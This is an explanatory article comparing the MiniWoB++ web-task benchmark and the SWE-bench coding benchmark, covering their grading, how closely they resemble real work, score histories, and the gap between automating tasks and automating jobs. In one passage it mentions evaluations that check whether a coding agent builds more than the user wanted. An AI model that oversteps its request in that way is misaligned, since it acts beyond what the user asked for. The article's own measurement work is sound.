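# How far the MiniWoB++ and SWE-bench agent benchmarks reflect real work

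## What agent benchmarks measure and why these two are compared

MiniWoB++ and SWE-bench are benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that act in steps and observe the result of each action before choosing the next. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring attempts. MiniWoB++ (2018) consists of short tasks on miniature web pages, such as ticking the right boxes in a form. SWE-bench (2023) consists of problems reported in real software projects, which the agent has to fix by changing the code.

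Researchers use agent benchmarks mainly to compare AI systems, but people also cite the scores in arguments about employment. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a newsletter article from a research group that tracks AI progress, says that researchers have relied mainly on complex benchmarks to anticipate when AI will be able to do people's jobs, and calls that approach fundamentally flawed. How fair that criticism is depends on the benchmark. MiniWoB++ and SWE-bench are useful to compare because they fall short of real work in different ways.

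### The parts of an agent benchmark

In an older kind of AI test, the system answers a multiple-choice question and a program compares the answer with a key. Testing an agent takes more than an answer key. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agent succeeds by completing a task from end to end, and that the test should check the final outcome, such as a changed file or database.

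An agent benchmark has five parts. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, such as a web page, a folder of code, or a simulated office. The *task* is an instruction and a criterion for success. The *permitted actions* might be clicking and typing, or running commands and editing files. The *grader* is the program or person that decides whether the agent did the task correctly. The *success rate* is the share of attempts that the grader accepts.

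Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software teams, illustrates the grader's role with a flight booking. The agent may finish by saying that it has booked the flight, but a sound grader checks the airline's database for a reservation instead.

An agent benchmark score measures a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Agents are also inconsistent from one run to the next. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row. The usual success rate is the 75% figure, although the 42% matters more to someone who needs the same chore done properly every day.

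### Three questions to ask of a score

If a language model scored 90% on the bar exam, and every answer was marked correctly, the score would still be little evidence of whether the model could replace a lawyer. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who point out that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. Lawyers find out what a client wants, notice when the other side has failed to send a document, and decide when to settle. The exam tests none of these skills, so a model could be hopeless at all of them without losing a mark.

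So there are three things to find out about a benchmark before reading its scores as evidence about work:

- **Grading:** does the grader judge correctly?
- **Resemblance:** do the tasks resemble work?
- **Coverage:** do they cover enough of it?

The bar exam does well on grading, middling on resemblance (the legal reasoning is real, the facts are invented) and badly on coverage.

Agent benchmarks often grade incorrectly. Zhu and colleagues say a benchmark has outcome validity when a positive result means that the agent did the task. They examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws in outcome validity in seven. Grading errors can also count against the agent. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, during a simulated booking, found a loophole in an airline's policy that would have left the customer better off, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

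Zhu and colleagues also define task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. A task doesn't have to resemble real work to meet this standard, so even a sliding-tile puzzle could meet it perfectly. Their example of a failure is τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that includes deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right response to these is to make no change, so an agent that returned nothing succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks and beat one built on GPT-4o. Fixing this serious defect would not make the tasks any more like an airline employee's daily work.

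Psychological testing has better terms for resemblance and coverage. *Ecological validity* concerns a test's relevance to real settings, and *content validity* concerns whether its items represent all the important aspects of what it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied these ideas to 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used at least some tasks that researchers had constructed. On coverage, 12.3% took all their items from conveniently available datasets. Most of these are not agent benchmarks, and many were not designed to measure performance at work, so the figures are better evidence of common practice than of flaws in the field.

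"Coverage" also has a narrower technical meaning. In *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on agents that use software tools, a benchmark has good coverage if its tasks require structurally different sequences of tools. A benchmark could meet this definition and still leave out most of what any one occupation involves.

### Automating a task and automating a job

If a benchmark did well on all three counts, its scores would be good evidence about *tasks*. Automating a task means having a machine do one piece of work that a person used to do, while automating a job means having it take over enough of those pieces, and the connections between them, that no employer needs a person in the role.

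Software development illustrates the gap between benchmarks and real work. O*NET OnLine, the US government's public database of occupations, lists 17 tasks for software developers. The one SWE-bench most resembles is modifying existing software to correct errors, adapt it to new hardware or improve it. Six of the others consist of conferring with, consulting, supervising or training other people.

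A list of tasks doesn't show how much time each one takes. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 developers at Microsoft in mid-2024 about how they had spent their previous working week. Debugging took about 9% of it, writing code about 11%, and communication and meetings about 12%. These percentages are rough, because the developers reported their own time, only 8% of those invited took part, and all of them worked at one company, which was in the middle of a security drive. If the 9% is right, even an agent that did all the debugging perfectly would save a developer less than four hours in a forty-hour week.

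What happens to those four hours is an economic question, and the answer varies from case to case. The remaining tasks may expand to fill them. McKay (2026), in *How much of your job will AI take over?*, reports on a model by the economists Lukas Freund and Lukas Mann that estimates the effects of language models fully automating the processing and analysis of records. In the model, average wages rose in occupations that do a lot of this work, because workers could spend more time on coordination and negotiation. However, people who were good at records and poor with customers tended to change jobs and earn less.

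Another answer depends on how easily a task can be separated from the rest of a job. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, point out that labour markets set prices for whole jobs, which bundle tasks together. If an employer can split off a task cheaply, AI takes over the task and the job shrinks, but if splitting it off is expensive, AI helps the worker, who stays in the job. *The task is not the job*, a Silicon Continent essay from the same line of research, gives travel agents as an example of both outcomes. Online booking easily separated ticketing from the agent's job, and employment in the trade is now more than 60% below its peak in the dot-com years. The agents who remained moved into planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

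The order of tasks matters too. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) summarises work by Demirer and colleagues in which AI takes over unbroken runs of neighbouring steps and firms then regroup the rest into new jobs. On that account, two occupations with the same number of automatable tasks could have quite different prospects, depending on whether those tasks are adjacent.

None of this implies that jobs are safe, since some travel agents did leave the trade. But a benchmark's success rate would be the same in every one of these cases, so readers can't use it to tell them apart.

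### The two benchmarks

MiniWoB++ descends from a research platform that *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced so that agents could learn to use the web through low-level keyboard and mouse actions. The two main difficulties it identified were collecting a large, varied set of interesting tasks and making them reproducible, with a clear definition of success, even though websites keep changing. MiniWoB, the 2017 collection of miniature web pages built for this research, avoids the reproducibility problem because its pages stay the same. In 2018 Liu, Guu and colleagues extended it with longer and more varied tasks under the name MiniWoB++. A typical task is to click a named button, pick a date from a calendar or log in with a given username and password, after which a program checks the result. The purpose was to study how agents learn, not to measure how well they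 could do a job.

Realism was a selling point of SWE-bench from the start. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an issue, which is a bug report or feature request, with the project's code from that time. The agent produces a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove, and the grader applies it and runs the project's own tests. In the original experiments, the best model resolved 1.96% of the issues. Anthropic reports that models went from 40% to more than 80% in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers selected in 2024.

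### The comparison by the makers of TheAgentCompany

The contrast between MiniWoB++ and SWE-bench comes from *The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, December 2024, revised 2025), which introduced TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software firm. Xu, Song and colleagues noted that some people expected AI to automate most human labour within a couple of years while others expected it to affect only a small minority of jobs, and they attributed the disagreement partly to a lack of suitable tests. They argue that a benchmark needs tasks from real work across several job categories to support any valid statement about AI and work. They give MiniWoB++ as an example of a benchmark with no relevance to real work, and they call SWE-bench very relevant, "but only over a limited scope of tasks."

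MiniWoB++ tasks do not resemble real work closely enough, while SWE-bench tasks resemble it well but cover too little of it. This comparison does not address grading, the third question.

Xu and colleagues go on to list what a workplace test needs:

- tasks from several types of job;
- communication with colleagues, because an agent in a workplace has to ask for information and pass it on;
- long tasks, with checkpoints along the way so that partial progress earns partial credit;
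- several tools, including web pages, programs, a command line and a chat system.

They add that researchers should be able to host the whole benchmark themselves, so that results stay comparable over time. This last requirement has more to do with good measurement than with resembling real work, and both older benchmarks meet it.

The paper compares 19 benchmarks, and MiniWoB++ and SWE-bench have the same marks in every yes-or-no column. Neither has diverse real-world work, interaction with others, or long tasks with checkpoints, and researchers can host both. They differ in the label for task type. SWE-bench is labeled software engineering, and MiniWoB++ is labeled "browsing", with a note that this has no association with real occupations. The matching marks make the gap look smaller than it is, because the diversity column doesn't measure depth, so a benchmark of genuine bug reports gets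 the same cross as a benchmark of toy calendar tasks.

The list should be read with some caution, because Xu and colleagues were promoting a new benchmark and theirs is the only one of the 19 that meets every requirement. Each requirement matches something office workers plainly do, but the comparison rests on judgement. Xu and colleagues did not test whether benchmarks with these features predict performance at work any better than benchmarks without them. The list also omits things that seem just as typical of jobs, such as vague instructions, which they mention only as a direction for future benchmarks. To their credit, they apply the distinction between tasks and jobs to their own work. They write that they did not cover the full range of tasks in any occupation, and they warn readers against concluding from TheAgentCompany alone that any job faces full automation.

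### The case for narrow tests

More realistic tasks can take longer to build and be harder to grade, so a benchmark is not necessarily better the more it looks like an office. TheAgentCompany's 175 tasks took 20 people about 3,000 hours to build, or roughly 17 hours a task, and a language model has to grade some of the checkpoints because no simple program can judge the result.

Narrow tasks avoid most of this. According to Anthropic's guide, graders that are ordinary programs are fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug, but they can reject a valid solution in an unexpected form and they miss nuance. The strengths probably matter more to a team that changes its agent every few days and wants to know the same day whether the change helped. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Its own tests for its coding agent, Claude Code, first covered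 narrow behaviors like concision and file edits, and only later covered complicated ones, such as whether the agent builds more than the user wanted.

Narrow tests also make failures easy to locate. If an agent picks the wrong date on a MiniWoB++ calendar, a researcher can check each of the few places where it could have gone wrong. If an agent fails to deliver a report that required reading a spreadsheet, questioning a colleague and running a script, a researcher can learn almost nothing from a result of "failed" alone. Checkpoints within the task help show where the agent went wrong.

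The same practical needs restrict what a benchmark can contain. Jimenez and colleagues chose programming because a good benchmark task has to be hard for existing models but easy to verify, and code comes with tests that a computer can run. Epoch AI points out that quick, regular, automatic scoring limits benchmarks to clean tasks with definite endings, while much real work is messy and has no clear end. It proposes instead giving current agents tasks that people actually do at work and judging whether the results are good enough to use. Its own trial of this method consisted of three tasks and one staff member's opinion of the results.

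## How MiniWoB++ is built and scored, and how its scores rose

### World of Bits and its miniature pages

Shi and colleagues created World of Bits, the platform behind MiniWoB, to move reinforcement learning research beyond simulated games. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Games had sped up this research, but they lack the variety of things that people make for their own use, which are plentiful on the web. The platform was meant to be "open-domain", so its tasks could concern almost any subject.

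Shi and colleagues had crowdworkers write questions that could be answered on a real website and record themselves finding the answers with a keyboard and mouse. Because live sites change, they saved the traffic between browser and server and used it to build offline copies. These copies only approximate the sites, because they have no stored response to requests that nobody made during the recording.

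The agents could complete a range of these tasks, but they learned little from human demonstrations. Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, note that the project had only 17 hours of demonstrations, and that agents trained purely to copy them solved 5% more tasks than an agent acting at random.

Later researchers adopted the miniature pages, MiniWoB. Each page is a small self-contained program, so it needs no saved web traffic. The public set had 80 tasks. Farama, the organisation that maintains the software today, counts over 100 in the extended version, MiniWoB++.

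### One task, step by step

Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, describe an email task that shows how the whole set works. The agent gets a page 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with a toy inbox on it, and the instruction "Forward Bob's message to Alice". A perfect attempt takes four steps:

1. Click on Bob's message in the list.
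2. Click the "Forward" button.
3. Type "Alice" into the address box.
4. Click "Send".

When the attempt ends, the page's code checks whether the right message went to the right person and returns a reward of +1 or −1.

Each part of this design makes learning easier to study. The tiny page limits where an agent can click. A typical task has 10 to 50 elements, whereas an airline's booking form that Liu and colleagues also tried had more than 200. Because the goal is in text, one agent can attempt every task, and it has to connect words to things on the page. The names and messages change with every attempt, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a series of clicks. Humphreys and colleagues count over 1.9 billion possible variations of the flight-booking task.

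Rewarding only the final result saves the designers from judging every possible route to it. Whether speed affects the reward varies. In Farama's example code, a correct click after two seconds earns about 0.8 instead of 1, while Humphreys and colleagues ignore speed. Most papers therefore report the success rate, counting any positive reward as a success.

Researchers also choose what the agent sees and what actions it can take. It can use a screenshot and move the mouse to a position, as a person would, or read the DOM, the tree of elements from which the browser draws the page, and name the element to click. The second option is easier but rules out some tasks, since an agent that can only click on named elements can't drag a slider or mark a point on a drawing.

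The DOM can also give an agent information that a person wouldn't get from the screen. One task shows a string of distorted characters, like the puzzles websites use to block bots, and asks the agent to type it. Humphreys and colleagues note that the same string appears as plain text in the DOM. When they removed the DOM from their agent's input, its performance fell by 75%. It fell much less when they removed the picture.

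### Why random clicking almost never works

Suppose the inbox has 20 elements at every step and the instruction contains three pieces of text the agent might need to type. The agent can click on any element or type any of the three texts into it, which gives 20 + 60 = 80 possible actions. If exactly one action is right at each of the four steps and any mistake ruins the attempt, a random agent succeeds on average once in 80⁴ attempts, or about once in 41 million. At one attempt a second, its first positive reward would take more than a year on average. Until then every attempt earns −1, so an agent that picks the right message and then presses the wrong button learns nothing from its correct choice.

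An agent that works from pixels is even less likely to succeed by chance. In *Cracking the Code of Action*, Cherif, Kondrup and colleagues (2025) divided the page into 1,024 cells and allowed four kinds of mouse action, which gives 4,096 possible actions at each step, even with all typing tasks excluded. If eight of those actions would work at each step, random choices would complete a four-step task about once in 69 billion attempts.

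The usual remedy is to train the agent to copy human demonstrations, a method called behavioural cloning, before letting it practise. With few demonstrations, the agent tends to copy the wrong things. Liu and colleagues saw agents press "Submit" before ticking all the required boxes, probably because every demonstration included that button while the boxes varied. Other agents got stuck ticking and unticking the same box.

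Their alternative, workflow-guided exploration, uses demonstrations only to narrow the search. From a recording of someone forwarding an email, a program derives loose recipes such as "click an email title, click a 'Forward' button, type something into a text box, click 'Send'". The agent then tries random actions that fit a recipe, and gradually learns which recipes tend to succeed. If a four-step recipe leaves four options at each step instead of 80, random choices succeed on average once in 256 attempts. A neural network trains on the successful attempts and learns to pick the right email by reading the page. Because it never trains on the demonstrations themselves, it is less likely to pick up their quirks.

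### What the 2018 extension added

Liu and colleagues wrote new tasks to test difficulties the original set lacked. Some are longer, with up to 12 boxes to tick. Some use synonyms, so the word in the instruction differs from the label on the page. In others, the layout of a form or the order of its fields changes from one attempt to the next. A version of the email task replaces the fixed instruction with paraphrases that crowdworkers wrote.

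The table gives success rates for nine of the eleven tasks used to compare the two training methods. Each method had ten demonstrations per task. "Steps" is the number of steps a perfect agent needs to complete the longest version of a task.

| Task | Steps | Copying, then practice | Workflow-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick up to 6 boxes (original set) | 7 | 98% | 100% |
| Tick 5 to 12 boxes | 13 | 0% | 84% |
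| Tick boxes named by synonyms | 7 | 51% | 94% |
| Fill in a form, order of fields varies | 4 | 5% | 100% |
| Fill in a form, layout varies | 4 | 99% | 100% |
| Act on a given number of matching tweets | 12 | 2% | 42% |
| Act on all matching tweets | 12 | 1% | 0% |
| Handle an inbox (original set) | 4 | 43% | 99% |
| Handle an inbox, paraphrased instructions | 4 | 28% | 93% |

Longer tasks were harder. Both methods solved the short box-ticking task, but the usual method scored zero on the longer version, and neither method could act on every matching tweet. On several of the hardest tasks, the workflow method did better with 10 demonstrations than the usual method did with 1,000.

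Two simplifications, both suited to a study of how agents learn, made these results easier to reach. The agent could type only words copied from the instruction, so it never composed any text. Liu and colleagues' 2018 results also covered only 40 of the 80 public MiniWoB tasks, the ones an agent could finish by clicking on elements and typing copied words. Many of the omitted tasks needed special reasoning, such as working out the angle between two lines or solving an algebra problem.

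They also tried the method on Alaska Airlines' mobile booking form. Their agent earned an average reward of 0.97 after one demonstration, compared with 0.57 for Shi and colleagues' best agent after about 80 demonstrations. This was impressive because, by their estimate, a random agent had less than a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of earning any positive reward. But the form was a copy, with a small script in place of the airline's server and the date fixed at 1 March 2017. The reward also gave partial credit for each correct field.

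### How the scores rose

Humphreys and colleagues at DeepMind showed in 2022 that the older method of combining imitation and reinforcement learning had mainly lacked data. They paid 77 people to record 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 tasks, about 6,300 hours of work, and trained a single agent, CC-Net, on all of them. Its average score matched the human average. With a thousandth of the demonstrations, about six hours' worth, the agent did not score significantly higher than with reinforcement learning alone.

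"Human-level" needs some care here. It is an average over tasks, and CC-Net scored nothing on two of them, one of which was to find and delete a file by typing commands. People had weak spots too: on a task with moving objects they succeeded 18% of the time and the agent 88%, most likely because network lag hampered the people. CC-Net also received a list of the texts that each task required, so it could choose one instead of spelling it out. (Without the list, it learned to highlight words in the instruction and drag them into the box.)

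Large language models then removed most of the need for demonstrations. Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two or three worked examples of each task, with no further training. Their method, RCI, has the model write a plan, criticize and revise it, and then adjust each action to fit the current page and the permitted commands. They evaluated it on 55 tasks, leaving out some common ones whose pages were too long for the models to read.

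In *Synapse*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 whole recorded attempts as examples, stripped each page down to the relevant parts, and had the system look up the examples that best matched the current task. The system succeeded on 99.2% of attempts across 64 tasks.

In *A Real-World WebAgent with Planning, Long Context Understanding, and Program Synthesis*, Gur, Furuta and colleagues (2023) instead trained a smaller model, HTML-T5, on web pages and then on demonstrations. On 56 tasks, it scored 67.1% with 12,000 demonstrations and 85.6% with 347,000.

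| Agent | Tasks in the average | Demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Net (Humphreys and colleagues) | 104 | 2.4 million | about the human average |
| RCI (Kim and colleagues) | 55, or 54 by Synapse's count | two or three per task | 90.6%, as given in *Synapse* |
| Synapse (Zheng and colleagues) | 64 | examples from 48 tasks | 99.2% |
| HTML-T5 (Gur and colleagues) | 56 | 347,000 | 85.6% |

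These figures can't be used to rank the agents, because each average covers a different set of tasks, and researchers tended to leave out the tasks their agents were badly equipped for. Synapse averaged 99.2% on 64 tasks, so its average on all 104 could be anywhere from 61% to 99.5%, depending on how it would do on the other 40. It might well have done fine on many of them, but that range of nearly 40 points is larger than most of the differences these papers report between agents.

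The agents also had different kinds of help, which makes their scores even harder to compare. Kim and colleagues say that they can't compare RCI directly with CC-Net, because CC-Net picked its text from a list while RCI had to produce it. RCI beat a version of CC-Net without the list by 6% but scored below the full version. Gur and colleagues' results table mixes figures that aren't comparable. Its caption refers to 56 tasks, but it includes Synapse's 99.2%, which comes from 64. It also lists CC-Net at 32.0%, a figure for learning from demonstrations alone, although the complete agent had matched human performance. The table therefore makes CC-Net look like one of the weakest agents ever tested on MiniWoB++, when it was probably the strongest of its time.

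### Training and testing on the same tasks

All of these agents had seen examples of most or all of the tasks they were tested on. CC-Net trained on the same 104 tasks it was scored on, and RCI's prompts included solutions to each task. The test attempts had new names, dates and messages but used the same templates, such as "forward this person's email to that person".

Humphreys and colleagues argue that their agent didn't simply memorise the answers, because the possible variations vastly outnumber the demonstrations. They also found that an agent trained on all the tasks together needed less practice on each one than agents trained on a single task, which would be strange if it memorised each task separately. This evidence rules out rote learning, but it doesn't show that the agent could handle a kind of task it had never practised. An employer would want to know that before using the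 agent on an unfamiliar system.

Synapse went further, since 16 of its 64 tasks had no examples of their own, and it succeeded on almost every attempt at them. But many of those 16 tasks closely resemble some of the other 48. For instance, examples of handling an inbox from paraphrased instructions helped with the ordinary inbox task.

Zheng and colleagues also ran Synapse on Mind2Web, a harder test with over 2,000 instructions for 137 real websites. With GPT-3.5, it chose the right action at 24% to 31% of steps and completed between 0.6% and 2.4% of whole tasks. The fall from 99.2% on MiniWoB++ is partly due to the scoring, because Mind2Web compares each action with one a person recorded, and there is often more than one way to do a task on a website. I expect more lenient scoring would raise the completion rate somewhat, but not close to 99%.

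Agents did much better on real sites when they had practised there. Gur and colleagues combined HTML-T5 with a larger model that writes code to control the browser, and trained the system on a few hundred recorded attempts at each of three sites. It completed 65% of 20 new instructions on a property site, 70% on a social media site and 80% on a map site. Familiarity also mattered in *Why Generate a Click?* (2026), which tests a component that picks an agent's next action directly instead of having the model write it out. On WebArena, a set of realistic websites that researchers host themselves, the whole improvement came from tasks whose templates had appeared in training.

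### How researchers use it now

By 2023 the best scores on the usual MiniWoB++ subsets were too close to the maximum to separate good agents from very good ones. The benchmark has stayed in use because it is cheap and quick to run. In 2025, Cherif and colleagues used 23 of its tasks for small-scale training. They had GPT-4o write code that finds the parts of a page worth clicking, and an agent limited to those parts learned more than ten times as efficiently early in training. *LifeMem* (2026), which studies agents that reuse past experience, uses MiniWoB++ as the easier stage of a curriculum and Mind2Web as the harder one. *System1-Arena* (2026) includes single MiniWoB++ tasks, such as entering a date or playing noughts and crosses, among its short checks.

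Some low recent overall scores come from small models. In *Why Generate a Click?*, agents with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters reached 53.1% and 55.4%. The experiment was about speed. A new component cut the smaller agent's time per step from 0.234 to 0.207 seconds and kept its success rate within 0.2 percentage points of the ordinary method's. These scores don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do, or that agents have got worse since Synapse.

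### What the tasks leave out

Someone who forwards an email at work has to sign in first, perhaps with a code sent to a phone, and may then have to search several systems for the message. The login forms in MiniWoB++ aren't connected to accounts. Its pages are also small and short. Gur and colleagues put the average simulated page at about 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and the pages of real sites at 7,000 to 14,000.

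Mistakes in MiniWoB++ have no lasting consequences. If the agent forwards Bob's message to the wrong person, the attempt fails and the inbox resets, whereas the same mistake in an office could send a salary list to a customer.

The instructions are also unusually clear. Humphreys and colleagues acknowledge that scripted goals, which code matches exactly to rewards, avoid the difficulty of working out what a person wants. A manager might write "send Alice the thing from Bob" when Bob has sent three things, and a sensible assistant would ask which one. In MiniWoB++ there is nobody to ask, and nobody replies, objects or changes their mind. Some researchers have since joined MiniWoB tasks into longer ones to add part of what is missing.

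### The case for testing basic interface skills

One defence of MiniWoB++ is that an agent that can't operate a date picker will often fail to book a business trip, even if it understands what the traveller wants. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument in *Back to Basics* and test it. They built MiniWeb, a set of 65 linked imitation websites with 369 tasks, and labelled the basic skills each task needs, such as filtering a list or setting a slider. They then tested ten agents built on small, openly available models. They left out closed frontier models because of the cost of running them, so the weaknesses they found may not apply to those models.

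The agents were worst at dragging and other gestures, with 12.4% success, compared with 38.0% for the next-weakest group of skills. In 72% of the failures, they reached the right slider or drawing area but then got the movement or the step right after it wrong. MiniWoB++ has dragging tasks, and CC-Net did well on most of them. But RCI and Synapse worked by clicking and typing, so their high averages are little evidence about dragging.

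It is less clear how much this matters for work. The dragging result is based on 17 cases per agent, and when Pham-Dinh and colleagues labelled the skills in 15,700 tasks from four earlier web benchmarks, only 0.3% of the labels involved dragging. Either the skill is rare in ordinary web use or benchmark designers have neglected it, and we can't tell which from the labels.

Their better argument is that small failures compound. The agents succeeded on 62% of tasks that needed one skill and on close to 0.62ⁿ of tasks that needed *n* skills, which is about 24% for three skills and 9% for five. If the pattern held generally, modest gains on MiniWoB-style exercises would produce large gains on whole tasks.

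Pham-Dinh and colleagues at first failed to produce such gains. They trained one small model on about 3,100 recordings of single skills. On websites it had never seen, its success rate rose from 55.3% to 80.3% on single-skill exercises but only from 38.7% to 39.2% on whole tasks. It got worse on three outside benchmarks. The model had practised mostly on exercises that end after one skill, and it often stopped before finishing a longer task. A test made only of short exercises would have shown a 25-point improvement without revealing this problem.

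The skills became useful when an untrained copy of the model broke each task into short instructions for the trained copy, which raised success on whole tasks to 58.1%. Two untrained copies working the same way reached 45.2%, so practice added about 13 points, but only for an agent that already had a way to decide what to do next.

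## How SWE-bench is built and scored, and how its scores rose

Jimenez and colleagues collected the SWE-bench tasks from GitHub, whereas researchers wrote the MiniWoB++ tasks themselves. GitHub is a website where programmers store shared code along with a public record of every change to it. Someone who finds a bug in a project can report it by filing an issue, and anyone with a fix can propose the code change in a pull request, which the project's maintainers review and may merge into the official version. A merged pull request that resolves an issue provides most of what a benchmark needs: a real problem, a solution the maintainers accepted, and often tests for checking whether a fix works.

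### From 90,000 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, because popular projects tend to have better maintenance and more thorough tests. They applied three filters and kept a pull request only if it passed all of them:

1. The maintainers had merged it, and it resolved an issue. This excludes rejected and abandoned work, as well as improvements that somebody made without reporting a problem first.
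2. It changed the project's test files, which suggests that the contributor wrote a test for the fix. This excludes fixes that people only checked by hand.
3. The code installed and ran, and at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. This excludes old code that no longer installs and changes that make no difference to any test.

For the third filter, a program ran the new tests on the project as it stood before the change, then ran them again after adding the rest of the pull request. A test that goes from failing to passing is a fail-to-pass test. Every SWE-bench task has at least one, because without it the tests couldn't show whether the project had been repaired.

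About one pull request in 39 passed the filters, which left 2,294 tasks. The filtering needs very little human work, so Jimenez and colleagues expected to keep adding fresh issues, including ones too recent for a model to have seen in training. But the tasks in the main set have stayed the same since October 2023, as Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI.

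The filters also favour fixes for small, isolated bugs because, as Brand and Denain note, these make up most merged changes that come with new tests. Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) rarely turns a failing test into a passing one, so very little of it passes the filters. To build a larger collection for training models, Jimenez and colleagues dropped the requirement for tests and gathered 19,000 examples from 37 other projects.

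### How the grader decides

The agent never sees the tests. The grader applies the agent's patch, then runs two kinds of tests. The fail-to-pass tests check that the patch fixed the problem. The regression tests, which passed both before and after the human fix, check that the patch hasn't broken something else.

For each task *i*, let *aᵢ* be 1 if the patch applies, *fᵢ* be 1 if every fail-to-pass test passes, and *pᵢ* be 1 if every regression test passes. Each is 0 otherwise. With *n* tasks,

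resolve rate = 100% × (*a₁f₁p₁* + *a₂f₂p₂* + … + *aₙfₙpₙ*) / *n*

Because the formula multiplies the three values, a task scores zero if even one test fails. The average task has about 121 tests, and a patch that passes 120 of them scores the same as an empty file. A clumsy patch still gets full credit if it passes every test.

How strict this is depends on what the tests cover. The average task has 9.1 fail-to-pass tests, but a few tasks with hundreds of them raise that average. In 60% of tasks, a single fail-to-pass test determines whether the agent fixed the bug. According to Brand and Denain, the regression tests in SWE-bench Verified can also miss damage in other parts of the project, because the grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed.

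### A two-line fix in Django

One of the simpler tasks, django-11451, comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its `authenticate()` function checks logins by looking up the username in a database and comparing passwords. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the issue's title, "ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None", along with the fix. `None` marks a missing value in Python, so Django was searching the database even when it had no username to look up.

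The gold patch, the human-written change that resolved the issue, adds two lines just before the search:

```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

If either value is missing, the function now stops before it reaches the database.

The check is easy to type, but an agent has to find the right function among thousands of files and put the check in the right place. On sites that identify people by something other than a username, such as an email address, `authenticate()` starts with an empty username and fills it in from another field. A check placed above that step would stop the function early and lock out every user of those sites.

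A hidden fail-to-pass test for this issue would call the function without a username and check that it makes no database queries. The regression tests would check that correct passwords are still accepted and wrong ones rejected, and that sites with email logins behave as before. The gold patch also covers a missing password, although the issue title mentions only the username. If the hidden tests include that case, an agent that fixed only the username case would fail.

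Most tasks involve somewhat more code. The average project has 438,000 lines outside its tests, and the average issue is 195 words long. The average gold patch adds or removes 32.8 lines across 1.7 files, but the typical fix is smaller because a few huge patches, the largest of them 5,888 lines, raise the average.

### Choosing the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified

Because a program had selected the tasks, some were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a setting called `copy` had no effect. To pass the hidden test, the code had to show a warning in the exact words the developers had chosen in a discussion the agent never sees, so even a skilled agent could not be expected to produce them.

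OpenAI hired 93 developers who knew Python to examine a random 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. Three developers separately scored each task from 0 to 3 on two main questions, whether the issue was too vague and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any one reviewer gave it a 2 or 3. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. With other faults included, OpenAI discarded 68.3%.

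That left about 540 tasks. OpenAI kept as many as it could of the tasks that would take a developer over an hour, then drew the rest at random to reach 500.

The rule is strict because OpenAI accepted losing some sound tasks to be more confident in those that remained. If each of the three reviewers independently and wrongly flagged one sound task in ten, the rule would discard 27% of the sound tasks (1 − 0.9³).

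GPT-4o with Agentless, an openly available scaffold, scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on Verified. Part of the increase came from an easier mix of tasks. About 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with 9% of Verified. But success rates also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as we'd expect if the review had removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

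The review improved the grading but made the tasks less like real work, because SWE-bench Verified leaves out the issues that most need clarifying. Engineers often receive vague requests, and finding out what the person meant is part of their job.

### What the Verified tasks require

OpenAI's reviewers also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who already knew the code. Brand and Denain compared these estimates with the size of the gold patches:

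| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | not given |

Leaving out the three longest tasks, the average is about 13 lines, well under half the figure for the original set.

The time estimates may be too low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had engineers fix four issues that the reviewers had estimated would take under 15 minutes each. The fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to be sure, and Brand and Denain note that METR didn't specify how well its engineers knew the projects. Someone new to Django could easily spend an hour finding where to make a two-line fix.

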